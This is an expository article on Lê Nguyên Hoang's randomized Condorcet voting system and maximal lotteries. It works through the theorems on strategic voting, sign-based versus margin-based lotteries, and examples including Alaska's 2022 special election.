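# Randomized Condorcet voting: Lê Nguyên Hoang's case for a lottery that resists strategic voting

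## The rule and where it came from

The randomized Condorcet voting system (RCVS) elects one winner from ballots on which voters rank the candidates. If one candidate would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote, the rule elects that candidate. Otherwise, it uses the two-way results to set each candidate's probability of winning, then draws the winner at random with those probabilities. Lê Nguyên Hoang, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the rule this name. In *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System* (2017), he recommended it for practical use, mainly because it resists some forms of strategic voting, in which voters misstate their preferences on the ballot in the hope of a better outcome.

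The trouble with familiar elections starts with how little information voters give on the ballot. Peyre (2017), in *Des mathématiques pour améliorer la démocratie*, a talk on Condorcet for the French Academy of Sciences, gave an example with 100 voters and three candidates: red, blue and an intermediate candidate, mauve. Forty voters rank red first, then mauve, then blue. Thirty-five rank them in the opposite order. The remaining 25 rank mauve first, 15 of them with red second and 10 with blue second. If each voter names one favourite, red wins with 40 votes, although 60 voters prefer mauve to red.

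Such a ballot also encourages strategic voting. Peyre's example, from that year's French presidential race, is a voter who likes Hamon best, finds Macron acceptable and detests Fillon. This voter may conclude that Hamon has no chance and vote for Macron. The totals then no longer measure each candidate's support. Strategic voting also hurts new candidates, because voters abandon those who look minor, and the resulting poor scores make them look even more minor.

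The Marquis de Condorcet proposed a remedy in 1785. Voters rank all the candidates, and the winner, now called the Condorcet winner, is the candidate who beats each of the others in a one-on-one majority comparison. In Peyre's example, mauve beats red by 60 to 40 and blue by 65 to 35. Mauve therefore wins even though 75 of the 100 voters do not think it the best candidate. Condorcet defended this kind of result by arguing that "is mauve the best?" combines two simpler questions, whether mauve is better than red and whether mauve is better than blue, and that a majority is a trustworthy guide only to the simple ones. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, defend the same standard on more political grounds, including that it favours a compromise candidate over two opposing extremes.

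Condorcet also found that the proposal does not always produce a winner. Majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and in such a Condorcet cycle none of the three beats both others. Two later theorems limit what any repair can achieve. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking, respects unanimity, and orders each pair by the voters' views of that pair alone must make one voter a dictator. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if three or more candidates can win, any rule that does not use chance either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes lets a voter gain by casting a false ballot. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover rules that use chance, so Hoang turned to lotteries.

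### From ballots to a lottery

In this literature, a lottery is a list of probabilities, one for each candidate, that add up to 1. The RCVS turns ballots into a lottery in four steps.

For every pair of candidates x and y, the rule first tabulates the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. Hoang calls this table the referendum matrix because each entry is the result of an imaginary referendum between two candidates. Filling it in takes more counting than an ordinary election. Peyre pointed out that 19 candidates form 171 pairs.

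The rule then discards the size of each majority. It replaces the table with a matrix A, where A(x,y) is +1 if the majority prefers x to y, −1 if the majority prefers y to x, and 0 if x and y tie or are the same candidate.

Majority preference can be extended from candidates to lotteries. If one candidate is drawn from lottery p and one from lottery q, the majority prefers p to q when it is more likely to prefer p's candidate to q's than the reverse. In terms of A, this means that the sum of p(x)·A(x,y)·q(y) over all pairs is positive. In the cycle above, for example, the majority prefers the certain election of z to a lottery that gives x a probability of 2/3 and y a probability of 1/3, because it prefers z to x, and the lottery picks x two times in three.

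The rule selects a lottery that no other lottery beats. Hoang calls this lottery the randomized Condorcet winner, but it is more commonly called a maximal lottery. This version is the sign-based maximal lottery because it uses only the sign of each majority margin, not its size.

The definition is easier to grasp as a game in which two players each secretly name a candidate, and the player whose candidate loses the head-to-head comparison pays the other one euro. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) and other recent computer science papers call this kind of contest a Condorcet game. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players should name that candidate. In a cycle, the game works like rock, paper, scissors. An opponent can exploit any predictable choice, so a good player randomizes. A maximal lottery is a way of randomizing that never loses money on average, whatever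 the opponent does. When both players use one, neither can gain by switching. Some political theorists interpret the players as two parties competing for the same electorate.

Such a lottery always exists, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. The theorem guarantees that in any finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a best way of randomizing, which secures at least a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does. The Condorcet game is the same for both players, so this payoff is zero, and a strategy that guarantees at least zero is by definition a maximal lottery. If no head-to-head comparison ends in a tie, there is exactly one maximal lottery. Ties are impossible when an odd number of voters rank all the candidates strictly, and the lottery then gives positive probability to an odd number of candidates. When ties leave several maximal lotteries,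 Hoang suggests choosing among them at random.

We can find the lottery p with a small linear program, a routine calculation that finds numbers satisfying a list of linear inequalities. The unknowns are the candidates' probabilities. Any lottery q is an average over single candidates, so it is enough to check p against each candidate. For each candidate y, the candidates who beat y must together have at least as much probability as the candidates y beats.

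The same inequality implies that a Condorcet winner is always elected. No candidate beats a Condorcet winner, so the first total is zero. The second total, which covers everyone else, must then be zero too, so the Condorcet winner has probability 1. A single calculation therefore covers both parts of "Elect the Condorcet winner, otherwise draw lots", with no separate procedure for cycles. The draw also seems uncommon in practice. Brandt, in *Practical Preferential Voting Rules*, cites an analysis by Scott Feld and Bernard Grofman of 36 real elections, all of which had a Condorcet winner.

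### An election with a cycle

In an example adapted from Hoang, 100 voters rank three candidates from first to last. Twenty-seven rank them x, y, z, 31 rank them z, x, y, and 42 rank them y, z, x. Hoang's manuscript prints the last ballot as y, x, z, but that order would make x a Condorcet winner and remove the cycle Hoang wants to show.

| Comparison | Votes | Margin | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | 58–42 | 16 | +1 |
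| y against z | 69–31 | 38 | +1 |
| z against x | 73–27 | 46 | +1 |

In a three-candidate cycle without ties, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. For each candidate, the sign-based rule requires the rival who beats them to have at least as much probability as the rival they beat. So z must have at least as much probability as y, x at least as much as z, and y at least as much as x. All three conditions can hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each candidate wins with probability 1/3, however large or small the majorities.

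The margin-based maximal lottery uses the numbers in the third column. It is the best strategy in a version of the game where the loser pays one euro for each vote of the margin. In this version, 46 times the probability of z must be at least 16 times the probability of y, and similar conditions hold around the rest of the cycle. Together they give 38% to x, 46% to y and 16% to z. In a three-way cycle, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Candidate x gets more than twice the probability of z despite suffering the heaviest defeat of the three, because y is the strongest choice in the game, having lost only narrowly, and x is the only candidate who beats y.

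A rule that doesn't use chance has to break the cycle. Condorcet's method, as Peyre describes it, accepts the majorities in order of size, starting with the largest, and rejects any that contradicts those already accepted. Here it keeps z over x and y over z, discards the 58–42 result for x over y, and elects y.

### Signs or margins

Writers on maximal lotteries often ignore the difference between the sign-based and margin-based versions. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018) set out to measure it in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*. Both versions belong to a family of rules, described by Peter Fishburn in 1984, that differ only in how they score a majority of a given size. The sign-based rule gives every majority the same score, while the margin-based rule scores a majority by its margin. Other rules in the family can put more weight on large majorities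 by using a steeper function.

In their most telling example, 49 voters rank three candidates c, a, b, 48 rank them a, b, c, and three rank them b, c, a. The majority preferences form a cycle, so the sign-based rule gives b a probability of 1/3, even though 97 of the 100 voters prefer a to b. The margin-based rule gives b 4%, a 2% and c 94%. The sign-based result is hard to defend on the ballots alone.

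The sign-based rule is attractive partly because it is convenient. It needs less information, and an equal three-way draw is easy to carry out and perhaps easier for the public to accept. But besides ignoring the size of margins, it can miss a change that would benefit every voter. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker constructed an election with nine candidates and five voters in which the sign-based lottery gives every candidate a probability of 1/9. All five voters would be better off if the probability of three candidates were moved to three others, because every ballot ranks each of the first three directly below one of the second three. The margin-based rule never misses such a unanimous improvement, and it is the only rule in Fishburn's family for which this holds in elections of every size. The two rules can also pick lotteries with no candidate in common. Both problems are rare. In millions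 of simulated elections, the three researchers found only a handful of cases with no overlap and none in which the sign-based lottery missed a unanimous improvement. When a Condorcet winner exists, the two rules give the same result.

### A rule with many discoverers

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the sign-based version of the rule before Hoang, in a paper published in 1965 in the proceedings of two summer seminars held in 1960 and 1962. Fishburn arrived at the idea independently and studied it in much more depth in 1984, using the term "maximal lottery".

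Others later rediscovered the lottery through different lines of research. In 1992 Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover asked whether, after two centuries, society should adopt Condorcet's procedure, and examined the sign-based lottery as a way to complete it. They thought Condorcet would have endorsed the lottery enthusiastically. The same year, David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan, who were studying generalized games of scissors, paper and stone, proved that the lottery is unique when there are no ties. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton proved this independently in 1993 while studying the set of candidates to whom the lottery gives a positive probability. In 2010 the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen arrived at the margin-based version and recommended it for practical use. They thought it was probably easier to implement than instant-runoff voting.

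Hoang came to the subject through Rémi Peyre, a mathematician who wrote three popular articles on voting for *Images des Mathématiques*, a website of the French research agency CNRS. Hoang dates all three to 2012, while Peyre's bibliography dates the last, "La quête du Graal électoral", to 2013. That article sketched the proof of what became Hoang's central theorem, and Hoang's acknowledgements also credit Peyre with hinting at a second theorem. In the working paper *The randomized Condorcet voting system* (2014), Hoang used the English name and strongly recommended the rule, especially where a Condorcet winner is likely to exist. The abstract spoke of introducing the system, but by the 2017 journal article Hoang had traced the earlier discoveries and listed the rival names, among them "game-theory method" and "Fishburn's rule". Hoang contributed the name, a rigorous analysis of when the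 rule resists strategic voting, and a long effort to promote it.

Interest in the margin-based version has grown since. Some researchers represent voters and candidates as points in a space and study a rule's distortion, which is how many times farther from the voters its winner can be, in the worst case, than the best candidate. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), every earlier rule with a distortion below 3 mixes a maximal lottery, or an approximation to one, with another voting rule.

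### The consistency theorem

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015; published in *Econometrica* in 2016) contains the best-known argument for maximal lotteries that isn't about strategic voting. The argument is a theorem that starts from two requirements.

Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the two groups together should be able to choose it as well. Composition-consistency governs how the rule treats near-identical candidates. Suppose half the voters prefer a to b, and a variant b′ joins the race, which every voter ranks next to b. This should not change a's chances, and b and b′ should divide b's old probability in the proportions they would get in a contest between themselves. If a and b had 1/2 each, and the rule would split a contest between b and b′ two to one, the new probabilities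 must be 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for b′. Together, the two requirements stop an organizer from steering the result by dividing the electorate or adding near-identical candidates.

No rule without lotteries can satisfy both population-consistency and composition-consistency, given some mild background conditions such as a limit on how often the rule may leave the outcome open. Among rules that use lotteries, only the one that returns the maximal lotteries can. The theorem needs both requirements. Random dictatorship, which draws one ballot and elects its top candidate, satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. A maximal lottery computed from the cubes of the margins satisfies composition-consistency but not population-consistency. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extended the result from fractions of an electorate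 to elections with a finite number of voters. Their version still assumes an unlimited supply of possible candidates. With a fixed list of five or more, another rule can meet both requirements and sometimes return lotteries that are not maximal.

Brandt's *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility* reports a related 2020 theorem that leads from Arrow's conditions to the same rule. With five or more alternatives, these conditions become compatible with treating all voters alike if voters judge two lotteries by which one more often gives them the better outcome. The collective choice is then a maximal lottery.

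Both theorems concern the margin-based version. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig define their lotteries from the margins and remark in a footnote that several other authors reduce the margins to signs first. The sign-based rule fails population-consistency. For example, the 100 voters of the earlier example can be combined with a second group of 99, in which 33 voters rank the candidates z, y, x, 33 rank them y, x, z, and 33 rank them x, z, y. In the second group the cycle runs the other way, with every majority 66 to 33. The sign-based rule gives each candidate a 1/3 chance in either group alone. In the combined group, y beats x by 108 to 91 and z by 102 to 97, so y wins with certainty. Under the margin-based rule the two groups choose different lotteries, so the requirement does not apply.

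Hoang cites the theorem as further support for the RCVS, and notes separately that some of the earlier papers use margins. Strictly, the theorem supports the margin-based rule. It supports the RCVS only where the two rules coincide, above all in elections with a Condorcet winner. For the sign-based version, Hoang offers a different uniqueness theorem, based on its resistance to strategic voting.

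## What Hoang proved about strategic voting

When a voting rule uses lotteries, a voter who is tempted to lie has to compare the lottery an honest ballot would produce with the one a false ballot would produce. Hoang's theorems depend on an unusual assumption about how voters make this comparison. Under the usual assumption, Gibbard's discouraging 1977 result had already settled which lottery rules resist strategic voting.

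Gibbard's 1977 theorem extends his earlier result to rules that use chance. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by submitting a false ballot. When there are at least three candidates and each is certain to win under some set of ballots, the only strategy-proof rules are random dictatorships, which elect a randomly drawn voter's favourite. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, give an example of how poorly such a rule can do. Three voters rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, one ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*, and one ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. Most voters rank *a* first and nobody ranks *a* last, but drawing one of the five ballots uniformly at random elects *a* with probability only 3/5.

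The theorem is so restrictive because its test for honesty is strict. It assumes that voters maximize expected utility, meaning that each voter attaches a number to every outcome and prefers the lottery with the higher average. An honest ballot must then be the voter's best choice whatever those numbers are. Suppose a voter ranks the candidates x, y, z, and an honest ballot elects y for certain, while a false one gives each candidate a 1/3 chance. A voter who strongly prefers x and is nearly indifferent between y and z would lie. The rule therefore fails the test, even though a more cautious voter with the same ranking would stay honest.

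### Counting better and worse draws

Hoang instead gives voters pairwise-comparison preferences. A voter prefers lottery p to lottery q if, when one candidate is drawn from each, the voter is more likely to prefer the candidate from p than the one from q. In symbols, the sum of p(a)·q(b) over all pairs in which the voter ranks a above b exceeds the sum of q(a)·p(b) over the same pairs. The RCVS compares lotteries in the same way, but uses the majority's preference between each pair of candidates instead of one voter's ranking.

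Only the order of the candidates matters here, not the distance between them. An equal three-way draw is as likely to elect x as z, so the voter who ranks them x, y, z is indifferent between that draw and a certain win for y, and no longer faces the temptation in the previous example.

These preferences can be intransitive. Brandt and colleagues consider a voter who ranks four candidates a, b, c, d from best to worst. The voter is indifferent between b for certain and a coin flip between a and d, since the flip is equally likely to turn out better or worse than b. The voter is also indifferent between that flip and one between b and c, but prefers b for certain to the flip between b and c. No assignment of utilities can represent all three judgements, because two lotteries with the same expected utility as a third must have the same expected utility as each other. The voters therefore don't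 maximize expected utility, and Gibbard's theorem does not apply to them.

A voter with these preferences can be seen as trying to minimize the chance of regretting the choice. Comparing two arbitrary lotteries this way takes some mental arithmetic, but Hoang's main theorem needs only the easy case, where honest voting is certain to elect x. The voter then asks whether a lie is more likely to elect someone better than x or someone worse. Hoang adds that more risk-averse voters would have even less reason to lie.

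### Condorcet-proofness

Whenever the voters' true preferences have a Condorcet winner x, a Condorcet-proof rule elects x with certainty if everyone is honest. In such an electorate, no group of voters who share a ranking can get a lottery they prefer to x by changing their ballots while everyone else stays honest.

The block can be of any size, and its members can submit different false ballots. In this respect Hoang's definition is more demanding than the usual definition of strategy-proofness, which considers only one liar at a time. A Condorcet winner must exist in the true preferences but need not exist on the submitted ballots, so the block can create a cycle. The definition doesn't cover cases where the true preferences already form a cycle, and it is hard to extend strategy-proofness to them. Brandt and colleagues later proved that with four or more candidates and an odd number of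 voters, at least five, no rule that always elects Condorcet winners is fully strategy-proof even under pairwise-comparison preferences, though such a rule exists for three candidates.

Hoang's central theorem, whose proof Peyre had sketched, is that the RCVS is Condorcet-proof.

The proof starts with how a block can change the head-to-head results. If the block likes a candidate better than x, every member already ranks that candidate above x on an honest ballot, so lying can only lose the candidate votes against x. Since x won that comparison when the block voted honestly, x still wins it. A block can therefore reverse only majorities it agrees with, and any candidate who beats x after the block lies must be one the block likes less than x.

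The rest follows from the definition of the lottery. On the submitted ballots, the candidates who beat x must together have at least as much probability as the candidates x beats. The block thinks everyone who beats x is worse than x, and everyone it thinks better than x still loses to x. So, on the submitted ballots:

P(worse than x) ≥ P(beats x) ≥ P(loses to x) ≥ P(better than x)

Here "worse" and "better" refer to the block's true ranking. A lie is at least as likely to hurt the block as to help it.

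### Fifteen voters and a false ballot

Hoang illustrates the danger with an example of 15 voters. Seven rank the candidates x > y > z, three rank them y > x > z, three rank them y > z > x, and two rank them z > y > x. The Condorcet winner is y. The seven voters who prefer x then try to stop y from winning by ranking y last, as x > z > y.

| Comparison | Honest ballots | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
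| y against x | 8–7 | 8–7 |
| x against z | 10–5 | 10–5 |
| y against z | 13–2 | 6–9 |

The seven already vote for x over y, so they cannot change that comparison. But they can reverse y's win over z, even though they prefer y to z, and this creates a cycle. At least six of them have to lie for the cycle to appear.

The Schulze method, which Markus Schulze described in 2011, does not use chance. In Hoang's account, it resolves a cycle by discarding the smallest majorities until one candidate is unbeaten. The smallest majority here is y's one-vote win over x, so the method elects x and the seven get their favourite. Condorcet's method also elects x, for the same reason. Under the RCVS, each candidate has a 1/3 chance of winning. Compared with a certain win for y, this gives the seven a 1/3 chance of a better result and a 1/3 chance of a worse one, so they gain nothing.

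The following calculation is not in Hoang's paper. After the lie, y beats x by 1 vote, x beats z by 5, and z beats y by 3. Each candidate's share depends on the margin between the other two, so the margin-based lottery gives 3/9 to x, 5/9 to y and 1/9 to z. The seven liars gain, because a result they prefer to y is now three times as likely as one they consider worse. Hoang's guarantee for blocks covers the sign-based rule, but the proof fails for the margin-based lottery because z's defeat of y counts three times as much as y's defeat of x, so a small probability of z can balance a large probability of x.

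The margin-based rule still protects against a single liar when a Condorcet winner exists. Brandl and colleagues proved that, in this case, no voter with pairwise-comparison preferences can gain by acting alone under any version of the maximal lottery. If the number of voters is odd and no ballot contains ties, one voter can at most turn a one-vote win into a one-vote defeat. Any candidate who now beats the true winner therefore does so by one vote, while the true winner still wins by at least one vote against every candidate the liar likes better, so the margins give the liar no advantage. In a large election, however, one ballot rarely changes anything, and the more serious threat is many like-minded voters adopting the same tactic.

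### Is any other rule Condorcet-proof?

Among rules that use only the winner of each head-to-head comparison, Hoang proved that the RCVS is the only Condorcet-proof one, leaving ties aside.

Hoang's proof starts with another rule that chooses a different lottery for some pattern of majorities. That lottery is not maximal, so the majority prefers some candidate x to it. In other words, the lottery gives more probability to the candidates x beats than to those who beat x. Voters who rank everyone x beats above x, and everyone who beats x below x, would therefore prefer the lottery to x. Hoang constructs an electorate in which x is the true Condorcet winner and a block of such voters can produce this pattern of majorities by lying. The lie gets them a result they prefer, so the rule is not Condorcet-proof. Every rule of this kind that breaks cycles without using chance is therefore open to manipulation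 by a block.

The result is weaker for rules that also use the size of each majority. Hoang expresses each margin as a share of the electorate and adds the margins for all pairs of candidates. If the total is below 1 and there are no ties, a Condorcet-proof rule based on head-to-head counts must choose the same lottery as the RCVS. In the 15-voter example, the margins after the lie are 1, 5 and 3, which add up to 9 votes out of 15, so any such rule must give each candidate a 1/3 chance. But the margins in the earlier 100-voter cycle are 16, 38 and 46, which add up to exactly 100, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

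The condition becomes much stricter as the number of candidates grows. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, so the average margin would have to be below about 2.2% of the electorate. Few contests with ten serious candidates are likely to be that close in every pairing.

Hoang could not characterize all the Condorcet-proof rules that use margins, and he suspects that RCVS is not the only one. Some lopsided results could have come from so few sets of ballots that deterring lies may not require a particular lottery. He also gives two informal reasons to think the theorem holds more widely than its formal condition guarantees. If the ballots nearly have a Condorcet winner, a lie could easily have produced them, so a Condorcet-proof rule probably has to choose something close to the RCVS lottery. And if the rule ignores candidates with no chance of winning, only the margins among the few serious candidates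 should matter. The theorem does not cover rules that use other information from the ballots, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first.

### Coalitions with different preferences

Condorcet-proofness covers only coalitions of voters who share the same ranking. Hoang also proved that when voters with different rankings can act together, no rule, whether or not it uses chance, can both always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists and prevent every coalition from lying in a way that benefits all its members.

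The proof uses four candidates, w, x, y and z, and seven voters. It begins with one set of submitted ballots that has no Condorcet winner. Each ballot might be honest, or the voter's true ranking might be slightly different.

| Submitted ballot | Number of voters | Ranking it might hide |
|---|---|---|
| z, w, x, y | 2 | z, w, y, x |
| x, w, y, z | 1 | x, w, z, y |
| y, w, z, x | 2 | y, x, w, z |
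| x, y, z, w | 1 | x, y, w, z |
| z, x, y, w | 1 | z, x, w, y |

The rule must determine one lottery from the submitted ballots alone. Let w, x, y and z also stand for the candidates' probabilities in that lottery.

Suppose the two voters who submitted z, w, x, y really rank the candidates z, w, y, x, and everyone else is honest. Then y is the true Condorcet winner. These two voters prefer z and w to y, and only x is worse for them. To avoid rewarding their lie, the lottery must give x at least as much probability as w and z combined (w + z ≤ x).

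If the only liar is the voter who submitted x, w, y, z, the true Condorcet winner is z. That voter prefers x and w to z, which requires w + x ≤ y. If the only liars are the two who submitted y, w, z, x, the true winner is x. They prefer only y to x, which requires y ≤ w + z.

Together, the inequalities give

w + x ≤ y ≤ w + z ≤ x

Since w + x cannot exceed x, the probability of w must be zero. The probabilities of x, y and z must then be equal, so each is 1/3. This is also the RCVS lottery for these ballots. Up to this point every group of liars shares one ranking, so any Condorcet-proof rule has to make the same choice.

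Now suppose the liars are the voters who submitted x, y, z, w and z, x, y, w. Each moved w, the true Condorcet winner, from third place to last. The first voter's true ranking is x, y, w, z, so the lie gives a 2/3 chance of a result better than w (x or y) and a 1/3 chance of a worse one (z). The second voter's true ranking is z, x, w, y, so the odds are the same, with z and x better than w and only y worse. Both voters gain, and any other lottery that prevented this would have let voters gain from one of the earlier lies.

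The two voters gain only if both lie. If only one lies, the RCVS gives w and two other candidates a 1/3 chance each, and the liar prefers one of those two to w but prefers w to the other. One lie reverses w's win over z, and the other reverses w's win over y. Each voter dislikes the candidate that their own lie helps but benefits from the other voter's lie.

Manipulation of this kind works only because the false ballots create a cycle. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) shows that if the submitted ballots must also have a Condorcet winner, no coalition can gain by voting falsely under a rule that elects that winner. The coalition can replace x with y only if a member who prefers x to y ranks y above x, and that member ends up worse off. But an election cannot reject ballots for forming a cycle, so the rule must specify what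 happens when there is one.

### Candidates on a left-right line

Hoang's last theorem shows that the RCVS does resist coalitions when voters' true preferences fit a left-right line in one of two ways. Preferences are single-peaked if every voter has a favourite position and, among candidates on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can be ordered from left to right so that, whenever a voter prefers the more right-wing of two candidates, everyone further right does too. Some sets of preferences meet one condition but not the other.

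In both cases, if there is a single median voter, that voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. The seven-voter example does not fit on such a line, because each of x, y and z is some voter's last choice, and with single-peaked preferences only the candidates at the two ends can come last.

To see why a line helps, let x be the median voter's favourite. Voters to the right of the median prefer x to every candidate left of x, so they can gain only if the lottery gives more probability to candidates right of x than to those left of it. Voters to the left of the median need the opposite. A coalition in which everyone gains must therefore be entirely on one side of the median.

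Suppose the coalition is on the right and preferences are single-crossing. If the member closest to the median prefers a candidate to x, all the other members do too, because they are further right. None of them would honestly vote for x over that candidate, so the coalition has no such votes to take away, and x still beats the candidate. The earlier proof then applies: every candidate who beats x is worse than x for the member closest to the median, and the lottery makes a worse result at least as likely as a better one. This member does not gain, which rules out the coalition.

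For single-peaked preferences, Hoang chooses a different member. He finds the nearest candidate to the right of x who now beats or ties x, and picks a member who really prefers x to that candidate. This member also prefers x to everyone further right, so the only candidates this member can prefer to x are those in between, and x still beats all of them.

The coalition can reverse x's wins over candidates on the left, although Hoang writes in this proof that it cannot. The seven liars in the 15-voter example did the mirror image of this when they made z beat y. The theorem is still true, because the final comparison of probabilities holds whether or not those wins are reversed.

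Other rules already resist manipulation on a left-right line. Hervé Moulin's median rule of 1980 does so for single-peaked preferences, and Alejandro Saporiti proved in 2009 that a variant resists coalitions when preferences are single-crossing. But both need an official ordering of the candidates and must reject ballots that contradict it. In politics, candidates may reject their place on the line, and voters may object to a ban on certain rankings. Elizabeth Penn, John Patty and Sean Gailmard proved in 2011 that without such a ban, any rule that resists coalitions and does not use chance must be a dictatorship, even if the true preferences are single-peaked.

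The RCVS accepts any ranking and works as long as voters' true preferences fit some line, even if nobody knows where the candidates stand on it. If voters are honest, the median voter's favourite wins without a lottery. The lottery matters only as a deterrent, because a coalition that creates a cycle cannot be sure who will win. How well it deters them depends on how voters feel about lotteries. A median rule needs no assumption about those feelings because it always elects one candidate for certain.

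## Where strategic voting still pays, and the objections to drawing lots

Hoang ended the 2017 article by "emphatically advocating" the rule's use in practice. He argued that it deters lies when there is a Condorcet winner, extends Condorcet's ideas naturally and is easy to compute. Hoang, who runs the YouTube channel Science4All, also presented the rule to the French public in two videos that Brandl and colleagues describe as immensely popular. They also list two free voting tools: a French website that uses the sign-based lottery, and Pnyx, from the Technical University of Munich, which uses the margin-based one. Hoang's article cites Pnyx as an implementation of the RCVS, although his guarantee against blocks of liars fails for the margin-based lottery that Brandl and colleagues say it uses.

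Although the article's title uses the word "strategy-proofness", Hoang acknowledges in the introduction that, by Gibbard's 1977 theorem, the RCVS is not strategy-proof for voters who maximize expected utility.

### Voters who would take the gamble

In Hoang's 15-voter example, seven voters who rank the candidates x, y, z can lie about their ranking and turn a certain win for y into a lottery that gives each candidate an equal chance. Suppose they value x at 1, y at 0.2 and z at 0. Honest voting gives them 0.2, while the lottery gives them an average of (1 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.4. If they value y at u instead, the lottery is worth (1 + u)/3, so lying benefits them whenever u is below 1/2, the midpoint between their values for x and z.

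Hoang replies that risk-averse voters have less reason to lie. This holds for voters who place y above the midpoint, like Peyre's Hamon supporter who could accept Macron. But a voter who dislikes y almost as much as z has little to lose from the gamble and doesn't need a taste for risk to take it. With three candidates, Hoang's assumption has the same effect here as placing every voter's second choice at the midpoint.

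The lie also requires at least six of the seven to take part, so nearly the whole block has to think poorly of y. Lying is more tempting under the margin-based lottery. That lottery gives z only a 1/9 chance after the lie, and the liars gain if they value y below 3/4.

Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 shows what such a lie might look like. Nick Begich, the more moderate of two Republicans, was the Condorcet winner. In Foley and Maskin's rounded figures, he beat the Democrat, Mary Peltola, by 46% to 43% and the other Republican, Sarah Palin, by 53.5% to 33.5%, with the remaining voters ranking neither. Peltola beat Palin by 49% to 45%. Alaska used ranked-choice voting, which elected Peltola.

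Under the RCVS, Begich would have won, but Peltola's supporters could have voted strategically against him. Voters who ranked Peltola first and Begich second made up 25.5% of the electorate. If just over 10% of the electorate, all from this group, had ranked Palin second instead, Palin would have beaten Begich, completing a cycle and giving each candidate a 1/3 chance of winning. Under the Schulze method, if the whole group had done this, Peltola would have won outright, because the method would have discarded Begich's narrow win over her. The lottery makes the tactic much less attractive because it could also elect Palin, but a Democrat who saw little difference between the two Republicans might still try it.

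### When the honest ballots form a cycle

Hoang's theorem does not apply when voters' true preferences already form a cycle. In the earlier 100-voter cycle, honest voting leads to an equal draw. But if the 27 voters who rank the candidates x, y, z move y to first place, y beats both x and z by 69 to 31 and wins for certain. Nine of them switching would be enough for y to win. The lie benefits those who value y above the midpoint between x and z. If they value x at 1, y at 0.8 and z at 0, for instance, they get 0.8 instead of an average of 0.6 from the draw. They abandon their favourite for an acceptable second choice, the same tactic Peyre criticized in French presidential elections.

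The other two blocks can do the same. The 31 who rank the candidates z, x, y can elect x by ranking x above z, and the 42 who rank them y, z, x can elect z by ranking z above y. If all three blocks do this at once, the cycle reverses and the result is again an equal draw.

Voters with pairwise-comparison preferences are indifferent between y and the equal draw, so they have no reason to lie in this example. With four candidates, they sometimes do. Brandl and colleagues give an election with three voters, who rank the candidates as follows:

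| Voter | Honest ballot | False ballot |
|---|---|---|
| First | a, d, c, b | – |
| Second | c, b, a, d | – |
| Third | b, d, a, c | b, d, c, a |

On the honest ballots, a beats c, c beats b and b beats a, and the lottery gives each a 1/3 chance. When the third voter swaps the last two candidates, c beats a, and the lottery becomes an equal draw between b, c and d. The swap replaces a with d, which the third voter prefers, so that voter gains under any utilities and under pairwise-comparison preferences. Every majority is two to one, so the sign-based and margin-based rules give the same result. Brandl and colleagues proved that every version of the maximal lottery has this weakness with four or more candidates and any odd number of voters from three up.

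A better-designed lottery would not solve the problem. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2024), in *Relaxed notions of Condorcet-consistency and efficiency for strategyproof social decision schemes*, start from the fact that, by Gibbard's theorem, no strategy-proof rule can always elect the Condorcet winner. Such a rule can guarantee the Condorcet winner a probability of at most 2/m, where m is the number of candidates, which is 2/3 with three candidates and 1/5 with ten.

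A simple rule reaches this limit by giving each candidate a probability of winning proportional to the number of head-to-head comparisons they win. With m candidates, there are m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, and a Condorcet winner wins m − 1 of them, so their probability of being elected is 2/m. Lying about a pair can only move probability from the candidate the voter prefers to the other one, so honesty is always best. But with ten candidates, one who beats all nine opponents still loses four times in five. Hoang's rule always elects such a candidate but gives weaker protection against lies.

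### How often would it matter?

Brandl and colleagues simulated 100,000 elections for each combination of 5, 11 or 21 candidates and 5, 51 or 501 voters, treating every possible tally of ballots as equally likely. With 501 voters, a Condorcet winner made a draw unnecessary in 75.2% of the elections with five candidates, 48.3% with 11 and 30.9% with 21. Even with 21 candidates, the sign-based lottery gave only 3.18 candidates on average a chance of winning, and the margin-based lottery 2.87. Random ballots of this kind produce fewer Condorcet winners than real ballots do, so they regard the results as upper limits on how often real elections would need a draw.

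They also tested manipulation in smaller elections, with three to six candidates and up to 29 voters. They generated 2,000 elections of each size and tried every false ballot for every type of voter, counting a lie as successful only if it would help the liar whatever their utilities. For the margin-based lottery, the share of elections where such a lie was possible quickly approached the share without a Condorcet winner, which is about a quarter for five candidates. For the sign-based lottery with five candidates, the share was much lower and fell as the number of voters grew, because one ballot rarely reverses a majority. The test did not cover groups of voters lying together or lies that help only under some utilities, so it does not measure the danger in the Alaska example.

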